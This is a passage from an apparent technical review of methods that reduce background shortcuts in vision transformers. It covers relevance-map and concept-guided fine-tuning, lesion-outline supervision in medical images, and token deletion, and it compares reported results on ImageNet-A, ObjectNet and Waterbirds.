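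Removing one loss term at a time gives better evidence about the cause. Without the background term, ViT-Base reached 19.1% on ImageNet-A instead of 24.1%, so about 60% of the gain disappeared. DeiT-Base lost nearly all of its gain (13.2%, against 12.9% before fine-tuning). Discouraging relevance on the background therefore improves accuracy on ImageNet-A beyond what the other two terms achieve. On ObjectNet, however, ViT-Base kept about two thirds of its improvement without the background term.

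### Object parts instead of whole objects

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) keeps most of this procedure but changes the masks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. An image segmentation system, GroundedSAM, then marks where each concept appears. Elisha and colleagues discarded concepts that GroundedSAM rarely found in 30 sample images of the class, leaving 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The mask for a training image covers all the concepts found in it.

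Their relevance map Φ comes from AttnLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network. Two terms align it with the mask:

L_concept = −(average of log Φ_p over the marked pixels)

L_non-concept = −(average of log(1 − Φ_p) over all other pixels)

The total loss is 0.8 (0.5 L_concept + 1.2 L_non-concept) + 0.2 L_cls, with the same L_cls as before. Training again used 1,500 images. The overlap between relevance maps and objects rose from 62.9% to 68.2% for ViT-Base and from 60.4% to 70.8% for DINOv2.

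They also trained ViT-Base with whole-object masks, keeping the loss the same, to see how much the concepts add.

| Masks used to fine-tune ViT-Base | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Whole objects | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| Concepts | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |

Whole-object masks account for most of the gain on both difficult test sets. The concepts add 2.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.6 on ObjectNet, and avoid the loss on ordinary images. This could be partly because a concept mask may extend beyond the object. Elisha and colleagues mention that a branch can support the label "lorikeet" and water can support the label "duck". But on Waterbirds, a mask that includes water would teach the model to use the shortcut. Their test sets don't measure this effect.

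With an adapted relevance map, the method also improved the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2. On ImageNet-A classes left out of fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 31.0%, about the same gain as for ViT-Base, which rose from 17.2% to 25.4%. Teaching a network which region to use therefore seems to help even if the network has no attention weights.

Some of the paper's figures should be read with caution. The fine-tuned ViT-Base has an ObjectNet accuracy of 54.3% in the main results but 42.3% in the comparison of masks, and the paper does not explain the difference. In the test without the classification term, six of the nine accuracies are within 0.1 points of those Chefer and colleagues reported for their own method, which is surprising because the masks and relevance maps are different. Comparisons within one table are more reliable than absolute figures, and the tests of single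 loss terms add little independent evidence.

### Whether masks or extra training explain the gains

Fine-tuning on relevance maps gives a model both extra training and information about where objects are. Chefer and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, which also use object masks but penalise the gradients of the output with respect to background pixels. After similar fine-tuning with human-drawn masks, ViT-Base reached 17.5% and 18.9% on ImageNet-A with the older methods, compared with 24.1% with relevance maps. Masks and extra training alone therefore don't produce the full gain. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Chefer and colleagues found the older methods hard to tune for transformers.

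The models improve about as much without human annotation. With TokenCut's automatic masks, the average gain was 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, compared with 5.8 and 5.0 for human-drawn masks. TokenCut does, however, use what another pre-trained network has learned about objects. Both studies also found similar gains on ImageNet-A for classes left out of fine-tuning, so the models aren't simply learning more about the classes they were fine-tuned on.

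The main experiments of both studies lack two useful controls. One is fine-tuning with misplaced masks, for example by giving each image the mask of another. If accuracy on ImageNet-A still rose, the location of the object could not be the reason. The other is fine-tuning with only the classification term. Without it, it is unclear how much the models would gain from 50 epochs of becoming more confident in their own predictions.

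### Whether the map or the computation changed

A model can satisfy a loss on its relevance map and still rely on the background. Cui and Fan showed that the kind of map Chefer and colleagues train assigns relevance mostly to the position from which the class token collects information. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a network to route information about the water through the bird's token, which would satisfy the loss while the prediction still depended on the water.

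The gains in accuracy prove that fine-tuning changed the models' predictions and not only their maps, but they don't prove that the models rely less on backgrounds. On a synthetic test set, Chefer and colleagues' ViT-Base gained 5.3 points for changes in an object's location, 7.1 for rotation and 5.4 for size. These tests change the object itself, so the model may have become better at recognising objects in general. Swapping the background behind each object and counting how many predictions change, as Ghosal and colleagues did, would measure background reliance more directly.

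The layer at which a method acts also matters. Wang and Lu compared corrections to the background's tokens before and after lock-in, the point where such corrections largely stop working. For ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, the best earlier correction gave a worst-group accuracy 8.6 points higher than the best later one. A method that corrects only the last layer's attention could produce an object-centred map but still leave most of the shortcut's effect in place. Inhibited self-attention avoids this limitation by replacing the attention formula in every layer.

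### Lesion outlines in medical images

Supervision by region suits medical images, since a lesion may fill a tiny part of the picture. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-B/16 to name the diagnosis and outline the lesion at the same time. For comparison, they fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, a model pre-trained to match medical images with text. They measured focus with Patch-in-Box, which is how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the lesion. This is essentially the same measure as Shi and colleagues' Point-in-Box.

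| Dataset | Measure | Labels only | Labels and outlines | BiomedCLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | Accuracy | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | Patch-in-Box | 7.1% | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Skin lesions | Accuracy | 83.0% | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| Skin lesions | Patch-in-Box | 39.3% | 26.8% | 76.8% |
| Collapsed lung | Accuracy | 84.7% | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Patch-in-Box | 4.0% | 12.1% | 7.6% |

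On skin lesions, training with outlines raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered Patch-in-Box by 12.5. The same model outlined the lesions accurately, with a Dice score (a measure of overlap) of 0.934 out of 1. Its patch tokens therefore held precise information about where the lesion was, even though the patch most similar to the class token often lay elsewhere. On breast ultrasound, BiomedCLIP's Patch-in-Box was more than five times the baseline's, with no difference in accuracy.

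On collapsed lungs, BiomedCLIP has better focus than the label-only model, but Bai and colleagues report two accuracies for the label-only model on this dataset. BiomedCLIP is more accurate than the lower figure, 78.9%, and less accurate than the higher one, so the opposite pattern of better focus and lower accuracy appears only against the higher figure.

These accuracies are for images from the same source as the training set, where a shortcut would still help, so they don't measure robustness. Bai and colleagues' evidence of shortcuts comes from breast ultrasound images with the lesion removed. The model's features still separated the diagnoses clearly in these images, and did so better than when only the lesion was visible. But if removing a lesion left a blank area, the shape of that area could reveal the diagnosis.

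### Deleting the shortcut's patches

Deleting a patch's token before the first layer leaves no doubt about whether the computation has changed. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, built a method on this that doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. It starts from a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and has five steps:

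1. Average each image's patch tokens after the last layer and sort the images into two clusters.
2. Take the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster and find the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster. The method compares the patches' keys in the last attention layer.
3. Choose the cluster more likely to contain a shortcut. Most of its images share one label, and the model tends to misclassify the exceptions with high confidence.
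4. In a new image, delete the tokens whose keys resemble the suspicious patches.
5. Retrain the final layer on images with these tokens deleted.

An optional step uses language models to describe the suspicious patches so that a person can check them. In a study, 50 participants picked out the shortcut from these descriptions 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on three shortcuts. In skin images, coloured bandages appeared in 1,000 of the 2,000 benign training cases but only 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones. In knee X-rays, they added a hospital tag to 50% of the healthy cases and 2.5% of those with arthritis. The third task was to distinguish cartons, many of which had the Chinese watermark, from similar storage containers without it. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

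| Shortcut | Fine-tuned ViT-B/16 | Tokens deleted | Tokens deleted, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandages | 51.7 ± 3.7% | 61.0 ± 2.4% | 74.7 ± 7.0% |
| Hospital tags | 37.3 ± 4.8% | 80.0 ± 8.6% | 81.7 ± 6.3% |
| Watermarks | 69.0 ± 4.2% | 75.0 ± 2.4% | 87.0 ± 6.5% |

The middle column is the cleanest test in this section because the network's weights are the same as in the column before it. Worst-group accuracy on the knee X-rays more than doubled. The method deleted tokens in every X-ray with a tag and in none without one, so the gain probably didn't come from deleting other patches. This result supports the idea that keeping a model from using a shortcut's patches makes it more robust. It also counts against the idea that self-attention avoids those patches unaided, because the original transformer had learned to use the tags.

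The method works only for cues that occupy their own region of the image. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, the suspicious patches showed clothing colour, jewellery and neckties. Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of the main tests because their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 already exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on it.

### Robustness without a change in attention

Robustness can also improve without any change in attention. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining trains a new final classifier on data with balanced groups and freezes the rest of the network, so the attention weights for a given image stay the same. In Wang and Lu's experiments on Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, averaged over a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50.

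Kuhn and colleagues tried it only on the ViT-B/16. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 59.3% with the bandages and from 69.0% to 80.3% with the watermarks, where it did better than deleting tokens without retraining. With the hospital tags it reached only 41.7%, about half the accuracy deletion achieved. The tag and the signs of arthritis may be too mixed together in the frozen features for a new classifier to separate them.

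Wang and Lu's results also allow a rough comparison between methods that use the shortcut's location and methods that use only information about which images contain it. Their correction needs a mask of the shortcut. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, needs only group labels and focuses training on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, the correction reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 91.0% for GroupDRO. The difference was larger on UrbanCars, at 77.3% against 68.9%.
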